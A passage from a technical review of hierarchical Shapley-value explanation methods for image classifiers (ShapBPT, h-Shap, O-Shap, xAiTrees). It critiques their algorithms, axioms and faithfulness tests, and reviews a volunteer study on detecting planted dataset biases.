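| SHAP Partition Explainer | Rectangles, halved along the longer side | No | Those with the largest weighted change in output |
| h-Shap | Rectangles, divided into quarters | No | Every quarter with a share above a threshold |
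| ShapBPT | Binary Partition Tree from colour range, area and perimeter | No | The region with the highest total share, within a budget |
| O-Shap | Regions between edges, merged by similarity of class score | Yes | All levels, usually four or five |

SHAP's Partition Explainer accepts any tree the user supplies; Rashid and colleagues used the version with rectangles for comparison. After each split, the program puts the four new tasks in a queue. It then takes the task with the largest product of change in output and weight in the average. Because it ignores the sign of the change, it also examines regions that strongly lower the score.

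ShapBPT keeps this procedure but replaces the rectangles. Rashid and colleagues say in the main text that it next splits the region with the highest total share. In their pseudocode, however, the queue is ordered only by the weight, which halves with every split. Taken literally, the pseudocode would go through the tree level by level, regardless of the scores. They call the algorithm conceptually equivalent to SHAP's, so the pseudocode probably omits the factor for the change in output.

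Like DSEG-LIME, both systems can miss effects that cancel. In the earlier example, where the background contains a photographer's logo and a cat toy, they would use their budget on the dog first and might never separate the logo from the toy.

The merging rule in ShapBPT also affects how much computation is needed. Without the area term, the trees become unbalanced, and some regions can end up very deep in them. On 100 photographs, removing the colour term lowered the best overlap with the objects' outlines by 24%, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by only 4%. The rule relies mostly on colour, so finding an object that blends into its background will probably take a lot of computation.

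#### h-Shap: skipping the empty quarters

h-Shap, the method of Teneggi and colleagues, saves more runs by making a stronger assumption. It divides the picture into quarters and calculates their exact Shapley values from 16 masked pictures. It drops every quarter whose share isn't above a threshold, divides the others in the same way and continues until the regions reach a minimum size.

The number of runs is at most

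$$16\,k\,\log_4 n$$

for a picture of $n$ pixels with $k$ relevant pixels. With a larger minimum size, the search ends sooner. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, finding a single relevant square of 16 by 16 that fits the grid takes four rounds, or 64 runs. The Partition Explainer would need 510 to isolate the same square, because two halvings do the work of one division into quarters. h-Shap is cheaper because it hides everything outside the quarter it is examining, while the Owen formula repeats each test with different parts of the surroundings visible.

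This shortcut is safe if the output is high as soon as any one relevant piece is visible. Teneggi and colleagues give the example of a blood smear that counts as infected if at least one cell is infected. With $k$ relevant pieces, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, and h-Shap gives the same result. For the same reason, h-Shap assigns an equal score to every region the search keeps, so its final map can't score the bars higher than the head.

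The assumption fails in the four-region example. If the regions were the four quarters of a picture, the wall would receive 0.13 in the first round, so h-Shap would go on to examine its parts. But it would hide the head and the bars while doing so, so the output would stay at zero and none of the wall's parts would receive a share. The wall would disappear from the explanation, even though hiding it in the full picture lowers the score by 0.4.

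The assumption also fails when the regions become too small. A 5 by 5 pixel piece of an infected cell is too small for the network to recognise the cell, so the map becomes inaccurate. Larger minimum sizes avoid this but weaken the mathematical guarantee. With regions of 64 pixels and few relevant pixels, Teneggi and colleagues can guarantee a cosine similarity to the exact map of only 0.125, where 1 is a perfect match. Because relevant areas can also cross the border between quarters, the researchers suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results, or using a tree that adapts to the picture.

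h-Shap is suited to finding dataset bias when a logo triggers the label by itself, but it is a poor choice for a cue that works only in combination with the animal.

#### O-Shap: edges first, then class scores

O-Shap is partly human-centric and partly model-centric. Its smallest regions come from Canny edge detection, a standard way to find contours in a picture. To build the larger regions, it shows the classifier each region $G$ with everything else masked, records the score $f(G)$, and merges neighbours for which

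$$|f(G_i) - f(G_j)|$$

is small. A cue that crosses the outline of an object starts in separate regions but can come together at the next level, which an object tree would not allow.

In the four-region example, the head alone scores 0.2, the body 0.1, the bars 0.3 and the wall 0. Pairing the head with the body and the bars with the wall gives differences of 0.1 and 0.3. Pairing the head with the bars and the body with the wall gives 0.1 and 0.1, so O-Shap should choose this second tree if the paired regions touch. But it would do so only because the scores are similar. The rule doesn't account for the extra 0.4 that the head, the bars and the wall produce together. Trees from gradient maps have the same weakness.

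The merging rule is also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues ask for the merges with the smallest total difference, but merging nothing gives the smallest total, zero. The method needs a threshold or a required number of merges, and they mention a stopping criterion without giving its value.

The finished tree is meant to satisfy a consistency condition called the positive T-property. If the classifier assigns a region to a class, it must assign the region's parent to the same class. For example, a dog's face shouldn't count as "dog" if the larger region around it doesn't. The paper correctly argues that rectangles can't guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add clutter that lowers the score.

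Their proof that O-Shap does guarantee it has two gaps. First, it assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. Neural networks don't generally work that way: two patches might each look like fur when shown separately but like a carpet when shown together. Second, the proof relies on merging only regions with similar scores, but the merging continues until the whole picture is one region. At some point it has to combine regions with very different scores, such as a dog that scores 0.9 and a background that scores 0. If the two counted equally, the average would be 0.45, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the merged region would no longer be classified as a dog.

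The condition is still a reasonable aim because it discourages merges that hide a strong cue inside a parent region with a low score. The logo and the cat toy in the background have very different scores, so O-Shap would tend to keep them in separate regions.

Zhou and colleagues say that the computation O-Shap requires grows between the square and the cube of the number of pixels. For 50,176 pixels, even the square is about 2.5 billion, but they report 2.52 seconds per picture with a ResNet-50. The software must therefore work with something coarser than single pixels or skip much of the tree, although the printed algorithm does neither. They also say SHAP's running time grows exponentially, but in their measurements it rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds while the number of pixels grew 64-fold, as one would expect from a program that limits its number of runs.

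### Why Segment Anything masks don't fit directly

Raw masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM) don't form a tree. At every split, the Owen formula follows the branch that contains a given pixel, so each pixel must be in exactly one branch. SAM removes duplicate masks by comparing their bounding boxes, which leaves many masks that share pixels.

Suppose a dog's collar is in both the mask for the dog and a mask for the bars behind the dog. The collar adds 0.2 to the output. If the algorithm follows only the dog's branch, the collar is already visible in half of the tests because the bars' mask is visible. In those tests the collar appears to add nothing, so its share is 0.1 and the other 0.1 is missing from the total. Gaps between masks cause a similar loss, because the pixels in them belong to no branch and can't receive a share.

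Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks from largest to smallest, which would remove the overlaps, but the result might not be a binary tree. They also give a version of the formula for any number of branches, but a node with $m$ children then needs $2^m-2$ new runs, which is 1,022 for a scene with ten objects. Pairing the objects first would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which objects belong together, and that choice would affect the shares, as it did for the head and the bars.

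### Do the ordinary axioms suit images?

Zhou and colleagues argue for Owen values on more basic grounds. They believe that two of Shapley's axioms, symmetry and dummy, suit images poorly, and that versions for groups should replace them.

They argue against the symmetry axiom on the grounds that two pixels in a convolutional network almost never make the same difference in every combination, because each interacts with its own neighbours. This may well be true, but the axiom only requires equal shares when the contributions are equal, so the objection shows that the axiom rarely applies, not that it is wrong.

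Owen values can treat equal contributors unequally. Suppose the only effect in the example were the extra 0.4 for the head, the bars and the wall. The three would be interchangeable, so each would have a Shapley value of 0.13. With the object tree, the head would have an Owen value of 0.2 and the others 0.1 each, because the head is in a different branch. This may be acceptable if the branches are meaningful to the user or match distinctions the classifier makes, but it is a drawback of using the tree and needs a justification.

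They object to the dummy axiom with the example of a patch of fur. Hiding any single pixel in the patch changes nothing as long as its neighbours are visible, so they conclude that the axiom gives the whole patch almost no credit, even though the network's prediction depends on it.

This objection considers one combination of visible and hidden pixels, but the axiom covers all of them. It applies only to a pixel that makes no difference even when its neighbours are hidden. If the patch as a whole raises the output, then uncovering its pixels one at a time must raise the output at some step, and the pixel uncovered at that step receives credit. Similarly, each eye adds nothing when the other is visible and 0.6 when the other is hidden, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. The objection is valid against hiding single regions, as xAiTrees does, but not against Shapley values.

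The replacement axioms also have problems. "Group dummy" requires that if a group as a whole never changes the output, each of its members receives zero. If a background contains a logo that adds 0.6 and a cat toy that subtracts 0.6, the group has no effect, so the axiom requires zero for both. The Owen value gives them 0.6 and −0.6, and therefore breaks an axiom that, according to Zhou and colleagues, only it satisfies. This violation is useful for finding dataset bias, because following the axiom would hide the logo's effect.

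They also leave out symmetry between groups, a condition that Teneggi and colleagues include. Without it, a rule that always uncovers the background first would still satisfy efficiency, linearity and equal treatment within groups, but the dog's total in the object tree would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

SHAP's documentation gives a better argument for groups. Calculating the credit for single pixels requires running the classifier on many masked pictures in which a dog's head is a scatter of visible and hidden dots. Its training data contained nothing like them, so its outputs for them may mean little. If the head is one branch of the tree, its total share depends only on pictures in which the head is completely visible or completely hidden. This isn't true if the tree divides the head between two branches, or for the shares of the parts within the head.

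## Which grouping is more faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier uses. Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary network uses, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by hiding parts of the picture and recording how the output changes. In these tests, model-centric trees do better in some settings and edge-based trees do better in others, but some of these advantages come from how the tests work.

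### How the tests score an explanation

The removal test hides the regions that an explanation ranks highest and measures how often the predicted class changes. A high rate suggests that the classifier relied on those regions. The keep-only test hides everything else. A low rate is better in this test because it means the highest-ranked regions were enough to preserve the class.

The two tests can disagree about a correct explanation. If a classifier needs only one of a dog's eyes, an explanation that selects one eye does well when only that eye stays visible. It does badly in the removal test, because the classifier can still recognize the dog from the other eye. If the classifier needs both eyes, the results are reversed.

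Neither test accounts for the size of the selected regions, so an explanation that selects the whole picture can pass both. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues therefore added the Pixel Impact Rate, which is the fall in the class output per hidden pixel:

$$\mathrm{PIR} = \frac{z_c - z_c^{\text{masked}}}{|M|}$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden pixels. This measure has the opposite bias. Hiding 100 pixels and lowering the output by 1 gives a rate of 0.01, while hiding 10,000 pixels and lowering it by 10 gives 0.001, although the second mask is much more likely to change the class.

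Insertion and deletion curves avoid a single cut-off. For insertion, the experimenter starts with a masked picture, uncovers the pixels in order of importance and plots the output. For deletion, the experimenter starts with the full picture and hides the pixels in the same order. If $S^{[q]}$ is the top fraction $q$ of the pixels and $N$ is all of them, the areas under the two curves are

$$\mathrm{AUC}^+ = \int_0^1 v(S^{[q]})\,dq, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}^- = \int_0^1 v(N \setminus S^{[q]})\,dq$$

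where $v$ is the output for the visible pixels. A good ranking has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

Even these curves can favour different trees for the same picture. In the earlier four-region example, the head adds 0.2 to the output, the body 0.1 and the cage bars 0.3, and the head, bars and wall together add another 0.4. Suppose the regions are equally large. The tree that pairs the head with the bars ranks the regions in the order bars, head, wall, body. Uncovering them in that order gives outputs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and an insertion area of 0.55 if straight lines connect the points. The object tree gives equal credit to the head and the bars, and to the body and the wall. If it breaks these ties to give the order bars, head, body, wall, its insertion area is 0.475, which is worse. But its deletion area is better, at 0.225 against 0.25 for the other tree, because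 lower is better for deletion.

The last kind of test compares the explanation with an outline of the object, usually one that a person has drawn. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an object has 400 pixels and the explanation highlights 500, of which 300 lie on the object, the union has 600 pixels and the IoU is 0.5. Rashid and colleagues calculate the IoU at every cut-off and report both the maximum and the area under the curve. The area depends heavily on the object's size. For an object that covers a quarter of the picture, a perfect ranking has a maximum IoU of 1 but an area of only 0.47. The area is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same pictures, but means little by itself.

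### The xAiTrees results

xAiTrees is the main source of evidence on the disputed question because it scores human-centric and model-centric trees in the same way. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The abstract of the journal version by Rodrigues and colleagues still calls the explanations "highly interpretable and faithful".

The researchers tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet18, on 512 photographs of cats and dogs and on 10,000 of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. The four trained networks had validation accuracies of about 98% to 99% on cats and dogs and 93% to 94% on CIFAR-10. For methods that assign scores, the researchers hid the parts of each image with the "25% highest scores". For LIME, which selects its own regions, they hid the regions it selected.

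These are the results for VGG-16 on cats and dogs. All the trees use the ordinary occlusion score. The two watershed trees have a minimum region size of 500 pixels, and the two Binary Partition Trees (BPTs) have a minimum of 200.

| Method | Class changed after removal | Class changed when only these regions stayed | Fall in output per hidden pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-square occlusion | 5% | 47% | 0.0046 |
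| Grad-CAM | 7% | 51% | 0.0011 |
| LIME | 7% | 16% | 0.0009 |
| Watershed from edges | 31% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| Watershed from Integrated Gradients | 43% | 19% | 0.0003 |
| BPT from edges | 51% | 11% | 0.0002 |
| BPT from Guided Backpropagation | 63% | 4% | 0.0009 |

The BPT from Guided Backpropagation did best in both class-change tests. Removing its regions changed the class nine times as often as removing LIME's. The tree probably hid a much larger area, though, since the output fell by about the same amount per hidden pixel for both methods. The ninefold difference therefore isn't a measure of how much better the tree is at finding important pixels. On ResNet18 the tree has a clearer lead, because the output fell about three times as much per hidden pixel as it did with LIME.

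Occlusion with a sliding square shows the same problem in reverse. Hiding the regions it selected lowered the output in 98% of the pictures, but rarely by enough to change the class. Its effect per pixel was about 20 times that of the BPT from edges and 5 times that of the BPT from Guided Backpropagation. On the cat and dog photographs, only a few settings of xAiTrees did better per pixel, and their averages are unreliable. The best one in the main comparison, a BPT from Guided Backpropagation with the CaOC ranking score, averaged 0.0052 with a standard deviation of 0.036, so a small number of pictures must account for much of the average. On CIFAR-10, most of the tree settings in the main comparison beat the sliding square per pixel, but their standard deviations were again many times larger than the averages.

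The network gives a completely grey picture the same label every time. With two classes, if half of the photographs show cats, hiding everything in the removal test would therefore change the class of about 50% of the photographs. The BPT from edges did no better, at 51%. Guided Backpropagation reached 63%, so the size of the hidden area alone can't explain its result.

Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 is an extreme case. According to Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, it hid almost the entire image most of the time. Removing the regions it selected changed the class in 47% of the images, more than with any of the trees, and keeping only those regions visible changed it in 0%. By these two tests it was the most faithful method on that network, but an explanation that highlights nearly everything is useless.

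### When the model-centric advantage disappears

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that model-based segmentation generally leads to more faithful explanations. Their full tables support a much narrower conclusion.

The choice of gradient map greatly affects the removal results. The next table gives these results for BPTs with a minimum region size of 200 pixels.

| Map used to build the BPT | VGG-16, cats and dogs | ResNet18, cats and dogs |
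|---|---|---|
| Edges | 51% | 41% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 63% | 55% |
| Saliency | 64% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 33% | 17% |
| Input × Gradient | 27% | 13% |

Guided Backpropagation is the only map that clearly beats edges on both networks. It is also the map that changed least in the earlier sanity checks, so its success is weak evidence that information from the network made the difference. Saliency, which passed those checks, did equally well on VGG-16 but had no advantage over edges on ResNet18. With 512 photographs, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 39% and 41% means little.

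On VGG-16, hiding the regions selected with Integrated Gradients lowered the output in only 56% of the pictures, compared with 95% for edges. This doesn't show that Integrated Gradients found the wrong pixels. High scores in its maps are scattered, so in many of the remaining pictures the tree probably had no suitable region above the minimum size. Among the pictures where the output did fall, the class changed in 59% with Integrated Gradients and in 54% with edges. That comparison isn't fair either, since the two groups contain different pictures, but it suggests that the tree often had no suitable region.

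The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The smallest regions had 4 pixels, the same share of the image as 200 pixels of a photograph, but far fewer scattered pixels have to merge to form one. On VGG-16, the BPT from Integrated Gradients changed the class in 50% of the images, compared with 44% for the BPT from edges. On ResNet18, the figures were 41% and 39%.

The winner also depends on the minimum region size. Here are the removal and keep-only results for the two leading BPTs on cats and dogs, with the figure for edges first and the figure for Guided Backpropagation second:

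| Minimum region | VGG-16, removal (higher is better) | VGG-16, keep-only (lower is better) | ResNet18, removal (higher is better) | ResNet18, keep-only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 51% / 63% | 11% / 4% | 41% / 55% | 19% / 18% |
| 300 pixels | 50% / 61% | 10% / 5% | 41% / 48% | 17% / 22% |
| 400 pixels | 47% / 54% | 10% / 7% | 41% / 42% | 18% / 25% |
| 500 pixels | 45% / 49% | 8% / 11% | 41% / 38% | 16% / 29% |

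At 200 pixels, Guided Backpropagation has a clear lead in three of the four columns, but at 500 pixels it has only a small lead in one. The main paper uses 200 pixels for its comparison because that setting performed best among 120 versions the researchers tested on the same pictures. Choosing a setting this way tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage.

The trend makes sense because objects and their parts are usually large, so edge trees lose little when small regions disappear. The finer patterns in a gradient map either vanish or merge with pixels that the network ignores. If the important cue is small, model-centric trees may therefore need a smaller minimum region size, which requires more runs of the network.

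With a watershed ordered by area, Integrated Gradients did better than edges on VGG-16, although it had done badly with a BPT. At 500 pixels, removal changed the class in 43% of the cat and dog photographs with Integrated Gradients and 31% with edges. On ResNet18, Integrated Gradients had no advantage, at 32% against 35% for edges.

But edges almost always do better on the keep-only test for this kind of tree. With the ordinary occlusion score, the tables give 64 comparisons between edges and a gradient map (four maps, four region sizes, two networks and two datasets). The edge tree preserved the class more often in 63 of them and tied in the other. Some differences are large. On ResNet18 at 500 pixels, keeping only the selected regions changed the class in 23% of the cat and dog photographs with edges and in 42% with Integrated Gradients.

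The paper discusses this result only briefly. Edge trees may more often group enough evidence for the class in one region, such as a whole face, while gradient trees group pixels that the network depends on but can't recognise without their surroundings. Region size could also explain the result, since larger regions have an advantage in the keep-only test. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for model-centric trees. The best-supported claim for them is that a BPT built from Guided Backpropagation with small regions finds areas whose removal often changes the predictions of these two networks.

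### ShapBPT and the comparison with rectangles

Rashid and colleagues tested more kinds of models than the xAiTrees team did, but they compared different trees. Their main comparison was between ShapBPT's colour-based BPT and the tree of rectangles in the SHAP Partition Explainer.

They ran seven experiments with automatic scores:

| Model | Task | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 574 |
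| Ideal linear model | Measuring the visible share of the object | 574 |
| Swin, a vision transformer | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 621 |
| YOLO11s | Detecting objects in everyday scenes | 274 |
| A convolutional network | Recognising facial features such as glasses | 400 |
| VAE-GAN, an image-generating network | Finding defects in hazelnuts | 280 |
| ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 593 |

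The comparison also included LIME and five gradient-based methods. ShapBPT, the rectangles and LIME each had budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. LIME used one segment for every five runs, so it had 20 segments at the lowest budget and 200 at the highest.

Rashid and colleagues report that the BPT consistently outperformed rectangles on the insertion, deletion and overlap scores. With only 100 runs, it surpassed most of the competing methods. They also ran an analysis of variance on each score, which rejected the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average. This is evidence that at least some of the methods differ, but it doesn't by itself establish that the BPT is better than rectangles.

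The design is stronger than that test because the BPT and the rectangles use the same rule for dividing credit and the same budgets, so the tree is nearly the only difference between them. The comparison is good evidence that regions that follow the picture work better than arbitrary rectangles when the number of runs is limited. But both trees are built without using the classifier. The experiments include no tree built from a gradient map, so they can't show whether human-centric trees are more faithful than model-centric ones.

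The ideal linear model is the artificial classifier from the previous section, whose output is the fraction of the object that is visible. The correct explanation therefore gives equal credit to every pixel of the object and zero to every other pixel. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased. It is a fair test of how quickly a method finds the outline of an object, but it covers only models that rely on whole objects.

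The evidence also covers vision transformers, not just convolutional networks. For Swin, most methods produced confused maps that gave much of the credit to the background, while ShapBPT's maps were clear and focused on the object. Rashid and colleagues treat this as a strength, and it may be one, but if Swin really used the background, the confused maps would be more faithful. A BPT can make any map look cleaner because it spreads credit evenly over large regions with sharp borders. The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence than how the maps look, since they depend on the model's output.

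### O-Shap and DSEG-LIME

O-Shap is more relevant to the disputed question because its tree starts with edges and then merges regions with similar class scores. Zhou and colleagues compared it with seven variants of SHAP on five image datasets and one tabular dataset, using five measures. They report that O-Shap had better precision, semantic coherence and running time than those variants.

The main alternatives are rectangles and SLIC superpixels, both of which ignore the classifier. O-Shap differs from them in both its starting regions and its merging rule. If O-Shap outperforms rectangles, the improvement could therefore come from the edges, the class scores or both. An experiment could isolate the effect of the class scores by starting from the same edge-based regions and merging them once by colour and once by class score.

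In one picture, O-Shap separates a phone's screen and keyboard from the background, while rectangles and SLIC give noisier maps. This is evidence that O-Shap's regions are easier to read, but it would be evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier also used those parts of the phone.

DSEG-LIME provides even less evidence about trees, since most of its experiments use only the first level of the hierarchy. It also forms its regions without using the classifier, so comparing it with ordinary LIME can't show whether human-centric or model-centric grouping is more faithful.

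### What grey masks do to the network

In the response-based tests, as in all masking methods, the network may react to the hole itself. Suppose a cat and dog classifier labels plain grey pictures "dog". Hiding any large part of a cat photograph will then often change the answer, while hiding part of a dog photograph will rarely do so. The average removal rate mixes the effect of losing evidence with this bias towards "dog". Reporting cats and dogs separately would reveal the problem. The bias can't fully explain the 63% result, because if half the photographs show dogs, at least a quarter of those must have changed class too.

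The outline of the mask can also carry information. Removing a cat along its exact contour leaves a grey shape that still has two pointed ears. In the keep-only test, a cat-shaped region may preserve the label even if the fur inside it contributes little. Both effects matter more for trees that follow edges, and would make those trees look worse in the removal test and better in the keep-only test. The watershed results on VGG-16 roughly fit this pattern, but no experiment in the xAiTrees preprint separates the effect of the outline from a real difference in faithfulness.

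Other ways of filling the removed region also have problems. Blurring keeps the colours and large shapes, so it may not remove a cue such as the green of a lawn. Random noise adds its own texture. A generative model can produce a natural-looking picture, but it may restore missing cage bars based on the surroundings. The result is more convincing if the same tree scores better with grey, blurred and generated fills than if it does so with only one of them.

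A vision transformer such as ViT-Base16 divides a picture into patches and can process the picture with some patches left out instead of painted grey. But its patches are squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an experimenter would have to round every region to whole squares. This would remove much of the difference between a tree that follows edges and one that doesn't.

A more drastic solution is to hide the selected regions in all the training pictures, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new network has seen grey holes during training, so they no longer cause surprising outputs. But this tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose every dog in the training data appears with cage bars and the original classifier relies on the bars. Hiding the bars forces the new network to learn muzzles and ears instead, and its accuracy may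 not fall at all. The test would then count against an explanation that correctly identified the bars. Retraining is a reasonable way to measure how much information a region contains about the label, but a poor way to check what an existing classifier uses, especially when someone is looking for dataset bias.

### Scoring by occlusion and testing by occlusion

xAiTrees with the ordinary occlusion score selects regions because hiding them changes the output. The removal test then hides the selected regions and measures the change in the output. Grad-CAM and LIME don't choose their regions this way, so xAiTrees begins with an advantage over them.

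The results with the CaOC ranking score suggest how large this advantage can be. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary occlusion with CaOC on the same trees lowered the removal rate from 49% to 8% for the BPT from Guided Backpropagation and from 44% to 11% for the BPT from edges. Changing the score shifted the rate by 33 to 41 percentage points, while changing the map shifted it by at most 5. LIME, at 31%, beat both trees when they used CaOC.

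The circularity is less serious when both trees use the same score, because each has the same chance to select regions that suit the test. But a tree with more regions gives the search more candidates, so one of them is more likely to produce a large change by accident. The minimum region size doesn't equalise the number of candidates, as the trees from Integrated Gradients show.

The keep-only test is less circular, since xAiTrees never scores a region by showing it alone. The tree methods have a smaller lead on this test. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, LIME changed the class in 25% of the images, the BPT from Guided Backpropagation in 24%, and the BPT from edges in 26%. On ResNet18, the figures were 30%, 32%, and 29%, in the same order.

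O-Shap has a related advantage because it runs the classifier on masked regions while building the tree. Those runs give it information that a tree built from colours doesn't have, so a comparison at an equal budget should count them towards O-Shap's total.

### When overlap with the object is misleading

Overlap scores avoid circularity, but, as with XRAI, they measure how closely an explanation agrees with people. If a classifier recognises dogs by cage bars, an explanation that traces the dog gets a perfect score even though it hides the fault.

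Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the same pixels as the human annotation. They argue that this shouldn't bias the scores, because they evaluate all methods under the same conditions. But equal conditions can still favour one method. A tree that follows colour and shape tends to find the outlines of objects whether or not the classifier uses them, while a tree built from the classifier's responses can find them only if the classifier uses them. On a biased model, the second tree would lose points for correctly showing that the model relies on other pixels.

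The score becomes useful if the reference outline marks the cue the classifier relies on. When the experimenter has planted a bias, they can check that adding cage bars to pictures of cats changes the label, then outline the bars instead of the dog.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would change only the map used to build the tree, and keep the same network, images, merging algorithm, region scores and method of selecting regions. xAiTrees already makes this possible. The trees should also have similar numbers of regions of similar sizes, because a tree with no region of the right size fails regardless of how faithful its grouping is.

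The experimenter should hide the same area of each picture for every tree, for example 5%, 10% and then 20%, and compare the trees at each step with the same fill. A tree then couldn't score better just by selecting more of the picture, and the Pixel Impact Rate would be unnecessary. Each tree should also be allowed the same number of network runs, including any needed to build it.

Both kinds of tree should be compared with random connected regions of the same sizes. If random regions did nearly as well as regions from a gradient map, the map would have contributed little. The rectangles in the ShapBPT experiments are a partial control for human-centric trees, but the xAiTrees tables include no such control.

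Researchers should choose the minimum size and the threshold on one set of pictures and test them on another. They should also include three classifiers that each rely on a cue of a different shape: a whole object, a small logo, and a strip where two objects meet. Edge trees will probably do well on the whole-object classifier, and model-centric trees will probably have their best chance on the strip classifier.

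## Do people find planted biases with these explanations?

The most direct evidence comes from a volunteer study that the xAiTrees researchers ran in 2024. They trained three ResNet18 networks to tell cats from dogs and planted a different bias in each by restricting the photographs of one class. Every cat was on a cushion in the first training set, every dog appeared with a grid in the second, and every cat appeared with a human in the third. Each training set had only 141 to 207 photographs, but the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

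Thirty-four people from South America, Europe and Asia took part. Their fields ranged from the humanities to biology and the exact sciences, and more than half were not experts in AI. For each network, they saw five photographs from the biased class that the network had classified correctly, with a second row of pictures showing which parts were important. They had to say on a form what these parts were, or answer "not identified" if most of the pictures had no important part in common.

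Ten methods produced maps for the same photographs. Four were versions of xAiTrees, each combining a tree built from edges or from Integrated Gradients with either ordinary occlusion or CaOC, a score based on ranking. The other six were Integrated Gradients alone, Grad-CAM, sliding-square occlusion, LIME, Ms-IV and ACE.

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) cuts many pictures of a class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar responses in the network, and ranks these groups, or "concepts", by importance for the class. It normally shows typical examples of each concept. For this study, the researchers highlighted the top five concepts in the same five photographs. This made the comparison fairer but may have made ACE harder to understand.

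Volunteers who named the background counted as having detected the bias, but they had to name the planted bias itself to count as having identified it. The form asked only what the maps showed, so a volunteer who wrote "cushion" counted as having identified the bias even if they saw nothing wrong with using cushions to recognise cats.

### What the volunteers named

The table gives the percentage of volunteers who detected each bias, followed by the percentage who identified it.

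| Method | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-CaOC (edges) | 46.9 / 18.8 | 59.4 / 46.9 | 57.6 / 36.4 |
| IG-Tree-CaOC (Integrated Gradients) | 0 / 0 | 29.4 / 26.5 | 57.6 / 39.4 |
| LIME | 14.7 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 50.0 / 35.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14.7 / 11.8 |
| ACE | 0 / 0 | 61.7 / 44.1 | 11.8 / 5.9 |

Tree-CaOC was the most consistent method. Its lowest detection rate was 46.9%, while every other method fell below 30% on at least one bias. The researchers write that it had the highest results for all three biases, but their figures show that ACE led to more detections of the grid and IG-Tree-CaOC led to more identifications of the human.

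Both exceptions are tiny. On the grid, the percentages fit 21 of 34 volunteers for ACE and 19 of 32 for Tree-CaOC. On the human, they fit 13 of 33 for ACE and 12 of 33 for Tree-CaOC. (The totals differ, probably because some people skipped questions.) Even the larger differences are uncertain with so few people. If 15 of 32 volunteers detect the cushion, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 64%. The researchers acknowledge that they had few volunteers.

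The same people judged all ten methods, so a better analysis would count how many of them succeeded with one method and failed with another. The totals don't show this.

For every combination of the ten methods and three networks, fewer than half of the volunteers could name the bias. The cushion was the hardest to name. Of the 15 people who detected it with Tree-CaOC, nine mentioned only the background. Part of a cushion could easily be mistaken for a sofa or a blanket, while a fragment of a grid is still recognisable by its regular pattern.

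A low rate for one person can still be useful to a team. If each person has a probability $p$ of naming the bias and five people look independently, the probability that at least one of them names it is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The result is 65% for the cushion, where $p$ is about 0.19, and 96% for the grid, where $p$ is 0.47. The real figures would be lower if people tend to miss the same cues. The team would also need a way to tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones, such as covering the suspected object and running the network again.

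Grad-CAM's result is the most worrying. On the grid network, every volunteer said that Grad-CAM's maps showed the animal. A grid is often directly in front of the dog, so a soft blob over both looks like it marks the dog. Someone relying on Grad-CAM would have concluded that this network was working properly.

### Did the networks learn the biases?

These percentages are success rates only if the networks used the planted cues. The researchers also tested each network on 5,109 ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, and the results suggest the three networks learned quite different things.

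| Planted bias | Accuracy on the unrestricted class | Accuracy on the biased class |
|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 86.9% (dogs) | 84.8% (cats) |
| Dogs with grids | 98.0% (cats) | 37.8% (dogs) |
| Cats with humans | 86.3% (dogs) | 81.0% (cats) |

The grid network labelled about 62% of ordinary dogs as cats, as we would expect if it needed a grid to label an image "dog". Imbalanced training data probably doesn't explain these errors. The grid network was trained on 85 cats and 56 dogs, but the human network's training set was more imbalanced, with 46 cats and 161 dogs, and that network still recognised most ordinary cats.

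The cushion network recognised 85% of ordinary cats, so it usually didn't need a cushion to answer "cat". It may still have used the cushion as extra evidence. But if it relied almost entirely on the animal, volunteers who answered "animal" were right, and those who answered "cushion" had seen a misleading map. In that case, IG-Tree-CaOC might have been the better explanation, since it led 88% of volunteers to answer "animal" and none to detect the cushion.

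Some evidence suggests that the cushion mattered. xAiTrees scores a region by hiding it, so if Tree-CaOC highlighted the cushion, hiding the cushion probably changed the photograph's rank. But IG-Tree-CaOC also scores regions by hiding them, and its maps mostly showed the cat. Both regions may have affected the output, in which case each map was correct but incomplete. A direct test would be to paste cushions into photographs of dogs and count how many labels changed to "cat".

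The grid results deserve the most weight because the right answer is clearest on that network. Tree-CaOC, ACE and the edge tree with ordinary occlusion had detection rates between 57% and 62% there, compared with 6% for LIME and 0% for Grad-CAM. The differences among the top three could easily be due to chance, but their lead over LIME and Grad-CAM is far too large to be explained that way.

### The edge tree and CaOC

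Tree-CaOC differs from LIME and Grad-CAM in both its regions and its score. The four versions of xAiTrees let us change one at a time. The table again gives detection followed by identification, in percent.

| Tree and score | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, ordinary occlusion | 20.5 / 2.9 | 57.6 / 39.4 | 42.4 / 12.1 |
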